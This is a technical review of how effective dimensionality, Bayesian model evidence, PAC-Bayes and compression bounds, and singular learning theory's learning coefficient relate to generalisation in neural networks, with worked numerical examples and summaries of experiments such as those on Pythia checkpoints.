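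Abbas and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, their generalisation error fell, and so did their effective dimension divided by the number of weights. This ratio can fall even when the effective dimension rises. If a network grew from 100,000 to 400,000 weights and its effective dimension doubled from 20,000 to 40,000, the ratio would fall from 20% to 10%. The results therefore don't show that larger networks use fewer directions. The second experiment is more informative because the network size stayed fixed. As the share of random training labels rose from 20% to 100%, the effective dimension rose along with the generalisation error.

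*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) approximates effective dimensionality with the trace, a simpler quantity. The two are proportional only when every eigenvalue is small compared with z, because h_i/(h_i + z) is then close to h_i/z and the trace is about z × N_eff. Otherwise, the same trace can correspond to very different values of N_eff. For example, one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 both give a trace of 100, but at z = 1 N_eff is 0.99 in the first case and 50 in the second.

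Glowacki trained transformers to distinguish two kinds of particle jet, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. One version was trained with an extra penalty for changes in its output when the jet's frame of reference changed. In a comparison of one selected network of each kind, the penalty cut the trace to 12% of its value without the penalty and the largest eigenvalue to 8%. In the earlier example with six eigenvalues, a tenfold fall in every eigenvalue would reduce N_eff only from 3.50 to 2.50 at z = 1.

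Accuracy on ordinary test jets was about the same, 94.2% without the penalty and 94.0% with it. The penalised network did better on jets from particles it had not been trained on, but its ranking score for top quarks was only 0.53, compared with 0.42 for the other network and 0.5 for chance. In this comparison, the network with the lower trace transferred better but did not have lower ordinary test error.

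Some papers use "effective dimension" for quantities outside weight space. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how many dimensions a network's final-layer activations occupy. A higher effective dimension in this sense goes with better accuracy after controlling for model size. This neither supports nor contradicts the findings about N_eff, which is a different quantity.

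### The same sum tested again

The closest later test of N_eff is by Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, who call it the soft rank. They compute it for the Fisher matrix of the averaged loss, with the weight-decay coefficient as z. Their theory extends Moody's. As n grows, the expected generalisation gap approaches

gap ≈ (squared error / model's uncertainty) × N_eff / n

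with the loss measured as minus the log likelihood. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, the ratio in brackets is about 1. An N_eff of 500 with 10,000 examples would then predict a gap of 0.05. For an overconfident model, the errors are large compared with the uncertainty, and the gap is larger than N_eff alone would suggest.

Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, varying the number of examples, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on how the networks are ranked, so taking a logarithm does not change it.

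| Measure, computed on the training data | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| N_eff | 0.84 |
| ½ × sum of log(1 + h_i/alpha) | 0.82 |
| N_eff with the K-FAC approximation | 0.78 |
| N_eff from the matrix's diagonal only | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.84 means that N_eff ordered 92% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the trace and 54% for the largest eigenvalue. This experiment is better evidence than the ResNet18 one because it varies more settings. It also shows that the trace is a poor substitute for N_eff. However, the top four measures in the table include the weight-decay coefficient, and the bottom two don't. Since weight decay affects the gap, some of the advantage may come from including it.

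Results with related measures are mixed. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* found that a different measure, based on the whole Hessian spectrum, correlated most strongly with the generalization gap in small networks trained to classify digits. *Local properties of neural networks through the lens of layer-wise Hessians* (2025), which examines each layer's Hessian separately, reports that networks with fewer eigenvalues near zero did better on test data, the opposite of what one would expect from N_eff.

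*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) restates the case for effective dimensionality as an explanation of generalisation but calls it a useful intuition, not a bound in itself. Shoham and colleagues' results suggest caution about using it to explain double descent. N_eff predicted the gap less well as networks overfitted more, because a network that is nearly certain of every training label gives little indication of how confidently wrong it will be on new examples. The second descent occurs among networks that fit nearly all their training labels, and Maddox and colleagues recommend effective dimensionality for these same networks.

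## Bayesian model comparison and generalisation bounds for large networks, 2017 onwards

In Shoham and colleagues' comparison, half the sum of log(1 + h_i/alpha) did almost as well as N_eff. This measure is the penalty in the model evidence for the directions that the data determine. It also appears in some bounds on test error, so it links effective dimensionality to both Bayesian model comparison and generalisation theory.

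### The price of a determined direction

For one weight, the posterior width divided by the prior width is √(alpha/(h + alpha)). A Gaussian posterior narrows separately along each eigenvector, so the volume ratio for k weights is the product of k such factors. Taking minus the logarithm gives

penalty = ½ × sum of ln(1 + h_i/alpha)

and the Laplace approximation to the evidence becomes

log evidence = −data misfit − ½ alpha |ŵ|² − penalty

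Natural logarithms give the penalty in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The table compares the penalty with gamma for the six eigenvalues used earlier, at alpha = 1.

| Eigenvalue h_i | Contribution to gamma | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.999 | 3.454 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.308 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.199 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | **3.50** | **7.36** |

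The two steepest directions add nearly the same amount to gamma, but the steeper one adds 1.15 nats more to the penalty because the data determine it about three times as precisely. Unlike gamma, which counts directions, the penalty also increases with the precision of each one.

If more data multiply every eigenvalue by the same factor, the penalty grows at a rate of gamma/2 per unit increase in ln n. With ten times the data, the penalty for the six directions would rise from 7.36 to 11.96 nats.

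The Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut, charges (k/2) ln n. For six weights and 1,000 examples that is 20.7 nats, nearly three times the penalty in the table. It charges every direction 3.45 nats, the price of the steepest one. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, point out that the criterion ignores both the prior and how far the posterior has narrowed. (Without a quadratic peak, the learning coefficient takes the place of k/2.)

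The penalty for a nearly flat direction is about h_i/(2 alpha), and for an exactly flat one it is zero. A million extra directions with curvatures of alpha/1,000,000 would therefore add a penalty of half a nat, while the information criterion would add 3.5 million. So the evidence does not penalise the number of weights as such, but small penalties can still add up. A million directions with curvatures of alpha/100 would add about 5,000 nats, and slowly falling spectra like those measured in language models contain many such directions.

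### The divergence between posterior and prior

Hinton and van Camp's description cost for a weight gives the same penalty by another route. Their cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(posterior/prior) over the posterior. Along the i-th eigenvector the prior variance is 1/alpha, the posterior variance is 1/(h_i + alpha), and the distance between the two means is the fitted weight. Substituting these into their formula and adding up the directions gives

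divergence = ½ × [alpha |ŵ|² − gamma + sum of ln(1 + h_i/alpha)]

At MacKay's best alpha, alpha |ŵ|² equals gamma. The first two terms cancel, and the divergence equals the penalty, 7.36 nats in the example.

The log evidence is exactly the average log likelihood of weights drawn from the posterior, minus the divergence. When the loss is quadratic, that average is gamma/2 below the log likelihood at the peak. In the example, gamma/2 is 1.75 and the divergence is 7.36, so the log evidence is 9.11 nats below the log likelihood at the peak.

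### PAC-Bayes bounds

In the late 1990s David McAllester proved that the divergence also limits test error. PAC-Bayes bounds, which descend from this result, concern a random network whose weights come from a distribution Q. One fixes a prior before seeing the data, and may then choose any Q. A simple version of the bound is

test error ≤ training error + √[(divergence + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

Both errors are averages over Q, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the training set. It holds even if the prior is wrong, but a bad prior makes the divergence large and the bound useless. For the six-eigenvalue model with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.093, so the model's test error would be at most 9.3 percentage points above its training error, provided that alpha = 1 was fixed in advance.

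Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied a generalisation bound to networks with many more weights than training examples. The networks learned to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy trained each network normally. Starting from the trained weights, they then adjusted the mean and variance of a Gaussian for every weight to make the bound as small as possible.

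They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights instead of zero. This is valid because the initial weights do not depend on the data, and it helps because the divergence between the posterior and the prior grows with the squared distance between their means. They also chose the prior variance from a grid fixed in advance and added a penalty for the choice. At the initial variance, this penalty is about 12 nats.

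| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | Divergence in nats | Training error | Test error | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 of 600 units, true labels | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | above 100% |

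The errors in the table are for the random networks. Between the first and third rows, the number of weights grows fivefold but the divergence grows by only two thirds. Between the first and last rows, the number of weights hardly changes but the divergence grows 39-fold, because memorising random labels requires many precise weights. Guarantees based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension cannot distinguish these cases, since they depend on the architecture and not on the labels.

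Tuning the prior variance makes the first two terms of the divergence nearly cancel, just as choosing alpha does. Fixing one weight to a tenth of its prior width adds 2.3 nats, so a divergence of 5,144 nats is roughly equivalent to fixing about 2,200 of the 471,000 weights that precisely, although the divergence is actually spread over many weights.

The bounds on the error are loose, at 16% to 22%, compared with about 3% for a bound computed from held-out images. They also apply only to the random networks, not to the trained network at their centre. Dziugaite and Roy suggest two reasons why the bounds are loose. Their Gaussians treat the weights as independent, so they cannot stretch along a flat direction that changes many weights together. Larger networks also have more symmetric copies, which a single Gaussian leaves out.

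The evidence can replace the divergence in some bounds. Lotfi and colleagues describe a result by Germain and colleagues (2016) for bounded losses, in which the upper bound on test loss falls as the evidence rises. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses an evidence-based bound for two-class problems and takes its good performance as a sign that the evidence reflects a network's effective capacity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* gives a related result for CIFAR-10, where a Gaussian process can fit altered labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well, but its evidence falls as more labels are altered.

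### Bounds from the size of a file

The same paper explains a simpler bound that uses one trained network and no random weights. Give every possible network a prior probability that falls with the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of a compressed file containing the network is an upper limit on it, apart from a small correction. One trains the network by any method, compresses it, measures its training error, and puts the file size into

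test error ≤ training error + √[(file size in bits × ln 2 + small terms) / (2n)]

Suppose a model with a billion weights stores each in 16 bits, and its training set contains 10 billion independent examples. The square root is then 0.74, so even if the model makes no training errors, the bound guarantees only that its error rate on new examples is at most 74%. Compressing the model from 2 gigabytes to 100 megabytes lowers this limit to 17%, as long as the compressed model still makes no training errors. Flat directions make compression easier because the data hardly constrain them, so coarse values are enough.

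For a language model, the bound depends heavily on whether documents or tokens count as examples. With 10 million independent documents instead of 10 billion tokens, the square-root term in the bound for the 100-megabyte file would be 5.3, too large to guarantee anything. But the simple formula does not apply to tokens, because tokens in a document depend on one another and a language model's loss has no upper limit. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, researchers have adapted the bounds to handle both problems and obtained informative guarantees for models with billions of parameters.

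Lotfi and colleagues note that the tightest generalisation bounds come from severe compression, such as deleting weights, rounding them or confining them to a subspace, which usually makes predictions worse. Adding weights to a deep network typically loosens the bound but improves the predictions, so these bounds are not a guide to which network to build.

### Evidence estimates for trained networks

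Researchers can use the evidence to choose among networks without held-out data, as MacKay tried with his robot arm. Smith and Le returned to this idea in 2017. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), they used the width of the minimum that stochastic gradient descent found as a Laplace approximation to the evidence, and used that to identify the best batch size.

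Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) extended the Laplace evidence to larger networks, using Gauss–Newton approximations to the Hessian. Their method can adjust some settings, such as weight decay, during training. They report that it did better than cross-validation and manual tuning on standard regression and image data sets, especially in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

These estimates also have the rescaling problem. In a layer with batch normalisation, halving the weights quadruples the curvature, so at alpha = 1 the penalty for a direction with h = 99 would rise from 2.30 to 2.99 nats. Re-estimating a separate alpha for each layer removes the difference, as it does for gamma. Antorán and colleagues (2022) examined how normalisation layers and stochastic training interfere with the evidence formula, and recommended changes for modern networks.

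Approximating the Hessian can also add a penalty to the evidence for weights that should not be penalised. In the thousand-weight model whose prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, suppose that every entry of the Hessian is 1. The Hessian then has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 of zero, so at alpha = 1 the penalty is 3.45 nats. A diagonal approximation drops the entries that link different weights, which leaves a thousand eigenvalues of 1 and raises the penalty to 347 nats. Doubling the number of weights would double this larger penalty. As with gamma, the diagonal approximation can never lower the penalty if no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative.

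Even the full Hessian describes only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose observations are sin(w) plus noise and whose prior on w is uniform between −a and a. The posterior has a peak for every period of the sine. Doubling a halves the height of the prior but doubles the number of peaks, so the true evidence stays about the same, while the Laplace estimate falls by half because it includes only one peak.

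### When the evidence and test performance disagree

Lotfi and colleagues object to using even the exact evidence to predict test performance. Their argument starts from an identity. The probability of a data set is the probability of the first example, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

log evidence = sum over i of log p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1)

Generalisation depends on how well a model predicts after learning from almost all the data. The last terms measure this, but the first terms, which measure how well the model predicts before it has learned anything, count just as much.

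In the earlier example with 99 readings averaging 0.3, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lowered the log marginal likelihood by 2.25 nats. If the first reading was also 0.3, it accounts for 1.94 of those nats, because the wider prior gives it a much lower probability. After all 99 readings, the two models make almost identical predictions.

A model can also have higher evidence while predicting worse. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to the ninth frequency. They compared a model containing all nine frequencies with one containing only the first three, giving every coefficient a prior standard deviation of 1. The nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. On average, the nine-frequency model predicted better once it was trained on more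 than 50 points, but its evidence remained lower than the smaller model's until there were 297.

The true coefficients were smaller at higher frequencies, with a standard deviation of 1/d² at frequency d. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model this prior, its predictions after 50 points were nearly the same as before, but its evidence rose to about that of the smaller model. This supports MacKay's advice to treat a disagreement between evidence and test error as a reason to look for a better prior. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes the same point about a textbook example in which the evidence selects a polynomial of intermediate order because all coefficients have the same prior. With a prior that shrinks the higher-order coefficients, the evidence could favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high order.

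Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, following Immer and colleagues' set-up. With the prior precision, alpha, fixed at 100, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. The correlation became increasingly negative at 0.1 and 0.001, although alpha had little effect on accuracy itself. The penalty formula suggests that this happens because lowering alpha from 100 to 0.001 adds 5.8 nats to the penalty for every direction that is well determined at both values. If one network has 1,000 more such directions than another, the penalty lowers its log evidence by a further 5,800 nats relative to the other's, even if neither network's predictions change.

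Fitting alpha to the data restored a positive correlation across the 25 networks, and fitting one alpha per layer made it stronger, in line with MacKay's experience on the robot arm. But with a single alpha, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks. Lotfi and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to choose how many prior constants to fit. The evidence is misleading if too few are fitted and can overfit if too many are.

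They demonstrate overfitting with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is a small neural network. They chose the network's weights by maximising the evidence on 50 points. This concentrated the prior on a curve through those points, so the evidence was high, but the model made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. MacKay had discussed an extreme case in *Bayesian Interpolation*, E. T. Jaynes's "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they turned out to be. This hypothesis has enormous evidence, but MacKay argued that it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which deserves a correspondingly tiny prior probability.

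When the data are used to choose among K priors, a PAC-Bayes bound adds ln K to the divergence, or 6.9 nats for a thousand priors. Dziugaite and Roy included a correction of this kind for their grid of variances. Maximising the evidence over continuous hyperparameters searches infinitely many priors without such a correction, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained six architectures, with 62,000 to 20 million weights, on between 250 and 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. The evidence correlated positively with test performance on small training sets and negatively on larger ones, and it heavily penalised networks with many weights. Part of that penalty may come from the diagonal approximation they used, as in the thousand-weight example. The approximation cannot explain the result with the sine and cosine waves, because they computed the evidence exactly there.

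### The conditional evidence

To fix this, they leave out the early terms of the sum. What remains is the conditional evidence, the probability of the later examples given the earlier ones. For the wave models, they conditioned on 85 of the 100 points and averaged over 200 random orderings of the points. The nine-frequency model then scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model 11.45, which ranks them correctly.

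The networks were trained on 80% of the data, and the probability they assigned to a further 15% was measured. That probability correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

The conditional evidence holds back examples much as a validation set does, so it gives up one of the attractions of MacKay's method. Lotfi and colleagues accept the resemblance to cross-validation. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes prove that the ordinary evidence is also equivalent to a form of cross-validation, in which p examples are left out and predicted, and the results are averaged over every choice of examples and every p from one to the whole dataset. The disagreement is thus about how much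 weight to give to predictions made from very little data.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional version can fail for the same reason as the original, because it still averages over part of the learning curve. For example, over examples 801 to 1,000, one model might lose a constant 0.5 nats per example while another improves steadily from 0.7 to 0.4. The first loses 100 nats in total and the second about 110, so the conditional evidence favours the first, even though the second predicts better by the end. According to Kirsch, this can happen when the model whose prior suits the data better is also further from the truth. The problem disappears with enough data, but the amount needed can be large.

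### Sampling along flat directions

Lotfi and colleagues computed a network's conditional evidence by averaging the predictions of 20 sets of weights drawn from the Laplace approximation. They first had to shrink the approximation's variances, usually by a factor of 10 to 1,000, because weights drawn with the original variances could predict very badly.

Along flat directions the posterior is as wide as the prior, so weights drawn from it are far from the trained ones. Their average squared distance is Trace(A⁻¹), which equals (k − gamma)/alpha. At the best alpha, the squared length of the trained weight vector is gamma/alpha. With a million weights and a gamma of 1,000, a typical sample is about 32 times as far from the trained weights as those weights are from zero. Maddox and colleagues found that predictions were stable along flat directions for steps of up to half the length of the weight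 vector, about one-sixtieth of the distance to a typical sample.

A direction that is flat at the trained weights may not stay flat far from them. In the two-weight network w2·relu(w1·x), every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the data perfectly. At (w1, w2) = (1, 1), the flat direction raises w1 and lowers w2 equally. A step of length 2 in this direction reaches about (2.41, −0.41), where the product is −1 and every prediction for a positive input has the wrong sign. With a prior precision of alpha = 0.1, the Laplace approximation has a standard deviation of about 3 in this direction, so steps of this length are common.

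Predicting with the network's linear expansion avoids this problem. The expansion around (1, 1) depends only on the sum of the changes in the two weights. This sum is zero along the flat direction, so moving in that direction doesn't change the predictions. However, the expansion may differ from the network.

Roy and colleagues (2024) explained geometrically why linearised predictions work and proposed a sampling method that keeps the original network. The method uses a random diffusion that takes the curvature of the weight space into account. In the two-weight example, many short steps, with the flat direction recomputed at each one, would stay close to the curve w1·w2 = 1, whereas one long step leaves it.

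Shrinking the posterior, as Lotfi and colleagues did, also keeps the samples close to the trained weights, but it makes flat directions add to the divergence from the prior. If the variance along a flat direction is a thousandth of the prior variance, that direction adds 2.95 nats, so a million such directions add about 3 million. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by giving each weight its own variance and adjusting the variances while testing the random networks on the training data. The divergence averaged 0.011 nats per weight across their 471,000 weights, and the training error rose only from 0.1% to 2.8%.

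## When the loss is not quadratic: the learning coefficient, 2009 onwards

A Gaussian can follow a curve of equally good weights, such as w1·w2 = 1 in the two-weight network, only near one point. The quadratic approximation can also fail with a single weight. Suppose the misfit summed over n examples is n·w⁴, which can happen when the prediction is proportional to w² and the right answer is zero. The Hessian at w = 0 is zero, so gamma is 0 and the Laplace approximation gives a posterior as wide as the prior. But with 10,000 examples and a prior standard deviation of 1, the true posterior standard deviation is about 0.06, so the data determine this weight well even though the Hessian is zero.

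Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* set out a theory of such cases that is now called singular learning theory. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Hessian of the expected loss has only positive eigenvalues at the best weights. All other models are singular, including neural networks, whose symmetries let different weights give the same predictions.

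### Volume instead of curvature

Let K(w) be the expected excess loss, meaning how much worse the weights w predict fresh examples, on average, than the best possible weights do. Watanabe's theory asks what share of the prior has K(w) below a small number ε, and how quickly that share shrinks with ε. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the answer as

volume ≈ constant × ε^lambda × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

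The exponent lambda is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The law holds if the prior is smooth and positive and K is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point.

If K = w², the near-optimal weights lie within √ε of zero, so lambda is 1/2. If K is a quadratic bowl in k weights, the near-optimal region is an ellipsoid whose k radii shrink in proportion to √ε. Its volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(k/2), so lambda = k/2 in a regular model, and 2·lambda can be read as a parameter count. In the thousand-weight model whose prediction uses only the sum of the weights, 2·lambda is 1.

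The table compares four losses on the square where w1 and w2 both lie between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior.

| Expected excess loss K | Share with K below 10⁻⁴ | Share with K below 10⁻⁸ | Non-zero Hessian eigenvalues at (0, 0) | 2·lambda | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| w1² | 1% | 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w1²·w2² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
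| w1⁴ | 10% | 1% | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

For a loss of w1⁴, the values of w1 with loss of at most ε lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, so lambda is 1/4 and the weight counts as half a parameter. Halving this range requires cutting ε 16-fold, compared with fourfold for w1².

The loss w1²·w2² is zero on both axes. At a point such as (1, 0), it curves upwards in one direction and is exactly flat in the other, so the Hessian gives the right count of 1. At (0, 0), where the axes cross, both Hessian eigenvalues are zero. The near-optimal share is √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so lambda is 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

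When K is a product of powers, as in the last three rows, lambda is one over the largest power, and the multiplicity is the number of weights raised to that power. For other losses, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which K takes this form. Such coordinates exist by a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, but finding them is usually feasible only for small models.

A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a bounded factor. This affects the constant in the volume law but not lambda. In the example used for Dinh and colleagues' objection, lambda is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues cite this invariance as an advantage of lambda over Hessian-based measures of flatness in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

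Lambda can depend on the true function as well as on the network, whereas in a regular model with k parameters it is always k/2. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives the example of a network with two weights, a and b, that predicts b·a²·x². If the true function is x², the best weights form a smooth curve and lambda is 1/2. If the true function is zero, K is proportional to b²·a⁴ and lambda is 1/4. The effective number of parameters, 2λ, is therefore 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

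### The evidence and the generalisation error

With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose expected excess loss is around 1/n or less. By the volume law, these weights make up a share of the prior proportional to n^(−lambda), apart from logarithms. Minus the logarithm of that share is lambda·ln n, which is the main penalty in Watanabe's expansion of the evidence:

−log evidence = data misfit at the best weights + lambda·ln n − (m − 1)·ln ln n + bounded remainder

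In a regular model with k parameters, lambda·ln n equals the (k/2)·ln n penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. For the misfit n·w⁴ with 10,000 examples, the exact penalty is 2.6 nats, and lambda·ln n accounts for 2.3 of them. The quadratic penalty computed from the Hessian is zero.

Lambda also determines the generalisation error when predictions are averaged over the posterior. For large n, the expected excess loss is about lambda/n, so a lambda of 500 with 10,000 examples gives 0.05 nats per example.

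The expansion also applies separately to the neighbourhood of each solution. Suppose one solution has a lambda of 10 and a loss 0.01 nats per example above the lowest, while another has the lowest loss but a lambda of 50. The first solution's misfit term is larger by 0.01·n, and the second's complexity term is larger by 40·ln n. The posterior puts more weight on the first solution up to about 43,000 examples and on the second beyond that. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller lambda takes up a growing share of the posterior as n increases. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle internal model selection.

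### Estimating lambda by sampling

In 2023, Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient, which applies the volume law only to weights near a trained solution w*. Their estimator relies on another result of Watanabe's. Raise the likelihood to the power β = 1/ln n, which makes the posterior wider. The summed loss, averaged over this tempered posterior, then exceeds its minimum by about lambda·ln n, so multiplying the excess by β gives lambda. With L for the loss averaged over the n examples, the estimator is

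estimate = nβ × [average of L(w) − L(w*)]

where the weights w come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (s/2) × (squared distance from w to w*))

The number s is the localisation strength, which keeps the samples near w*. (Papers often write it as gamma, but it is not MacKay's gamma.)

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a modified form of training. Starting at w*, each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them slightly back towards w* and adds Gaussian noise. The estimate uses the average loss along this path. Without the pull towards w*, and with exact sampling over all values of w, the estimate gives the correct values of 1/2 for K = w² and 1/4 for K = w⁴.

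### The estimator in a quadratic basin

A few lines of algebra connect this estimator to MacKay's count. Suppose the loss is quadratic around w*, and let u_i be the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. The summed misfit then rises by the sum of ½ h_i·u_i², so L rises by this sum divided by n. Along each eigenvector, the sampling distribution is a Gaussian of precision βh_i + s, and the average of u_i² is 1/(βh_i + s). Therefore

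average of L(w) − L(w*) = (1/2n) × sum of h_i / (βh_i + s)

estimate = ½ × sum of βh_i / (βh_i + s)

This is half of MacKay's gamma, with the tempered curvatures βh_i in place of h_i and the localisation strength s in place of alpha. It also equals ½ N_eff(H, s/β). If β = 1 and s = alpha, the estimate equals gamma/2. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) gives a more general formula that reduces to the same sum when the slope at w* is zero.

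For the six eigenvalues used earlier, lambda is 3 because all six are positive. With β = 1 and s = 1, the estimate is 1.75. Lowering β to 1/ln 1,000 reduces it to 1.33. The estimate approaches 3 only as s becomes small compared with every βh_i, so that even the flattest curved direction counts in full. In a quadratic basin, the estimator at ordinary settings therefore measures the effective number of parameters at a chosen scale.

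The estimate is therefore less invariant than lambda. In the two-weight network, under the quadratic approximation with β = s = 1, it rises from 0.33 at (1, 1) to 0.50 at (10, 0.1). The estimate improves on gamma when the loss is not quadratic. For example, when the loss is w⁴, gamma is zero regardless of the number of examples.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimator on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Lambda should predict how coarsely one can round a model's weights. Rounding each of k weights to a grid of spacing r puts the trained weights in a cell of volume r^k. If that cell has to fit within the region of excess loss below ε, whose volume is roughly ε^lambda, then each weight needs about

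(lambda/k) × log₂(1/ε) bits

They rounded the weights of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and looked for the smallest number of grid values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats or less. Models with higher estimated learning coefficients needed finer grids. The relation was nearly linear over many checkpoints of each model, with R² about 0.98 or higher, but they left some checkpoints out of the fits. They also excluded late checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

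Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, the results mostly followed the expected trend, though the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. Models with higher estimates tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, but the results for noise of a fixed size were more complicated. When Urdshals and colleagues deleted attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words), the loss curves were too uneven to compare with the estimates.

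The straight lines are weaker evidence for the formula than an R² of 0.98 suggests. The formula makes the number of bits proportional to lambda, but the plots show the number of grid values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Taken literally, the formula would also allow at most half a bit per weight at a tolerance of 0.5 nats, since lambda cannot exceed k/2. Both the estimate of lambda and the required number of grid values generally rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves when they plotted the number of grid values against the training step, so any quantity that rises steadily with training could fit well.

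They warn that the estimates may be far from the true coefficients. They used nβ = 30 and s = 300 because the β recommended by theory gave unstable results. The estimates came out in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which they call unrealistic. The quadratic formula suggests a possible reason, which is that directions with low curvature add very little at these settings. A direction adds 0.25 to the estimate if the averaged loss has curvature 10 along it, but only 0.0005 if the curvature is 0.01. Even so, the samples spread beyond a small basin. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 nats above the trained model's, far more than the 0.5 nats allowed for rounding.

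Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only within one model, using the same settings throughout training. They also note that the theory assumes independent examples and does not yet cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Noise and sampler settings

The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, so it can give invalid negative estimates before training has finished, when the samples can have a lower loss than w*. Cai trained five small networks on handwritten digits, and after the first pass through the data the average estimate was −3,161.

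Imai proposed an alternative in 2019 that multiplies the variance of the loss over the samples by (nβ)², so it needs no baseline. In a quadratic basin with zero slope, it gives half the sum of the squares of βh_i/(βh_i + s). With β = 1 and s = alpha, this is half the count that Curth and colleagues' method gives for ridge regression at the training inputs. For the six eigenvalues with β = s = 1, the variance method gives 1.53 and the standard estimator gives 1.75. Both converge to lambda in the limit, but they measure different things at ordinary settings.

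The variance method can overestimate lambda when the loss is evaluated on small batches, because the batch noise looks like real variation between samples. For K = w², where lambda is 1/2, this noise raised the estimate to 6.8. Cai evaluated each sample on several batches, estimated the noise from how much the results differed, and subtracted it, which brought the estimate down to 0.58.

In the digit networks, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected value then kept falling until training ended at 100 passes, while the corrected value rose by 27%. The corrected value also depended heavily on the localisation radius. At the end of training, it was 70 with half the standard radius, 228 with the standard radius, 564 with twice that and 894 with four times. A larger radius means a smaller s, so more directions count in a quadratic basin.

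Even with perfect sampling, an estimate can fall well below its limit. For w1²·w2², with nβ = 10,000 and a localisation radius of 2, Cai calculates that the standard estimator gives 0.43, while the limit is 0.5. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(nβ). By Cai's approximation for samples centred on the crossing, reaching 0.49 would take an nβ of about 2 × 10⁴¹.

### Exact values for small networks

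Researchers can test these estimators against exact coefficients. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, presented the first algorithm that always finds the exact local coefficient when K behaves like a polynomial in two weights. They applied it to networks that use the same two weights in every layer, and found that lambda can fall as the number of layers grows.

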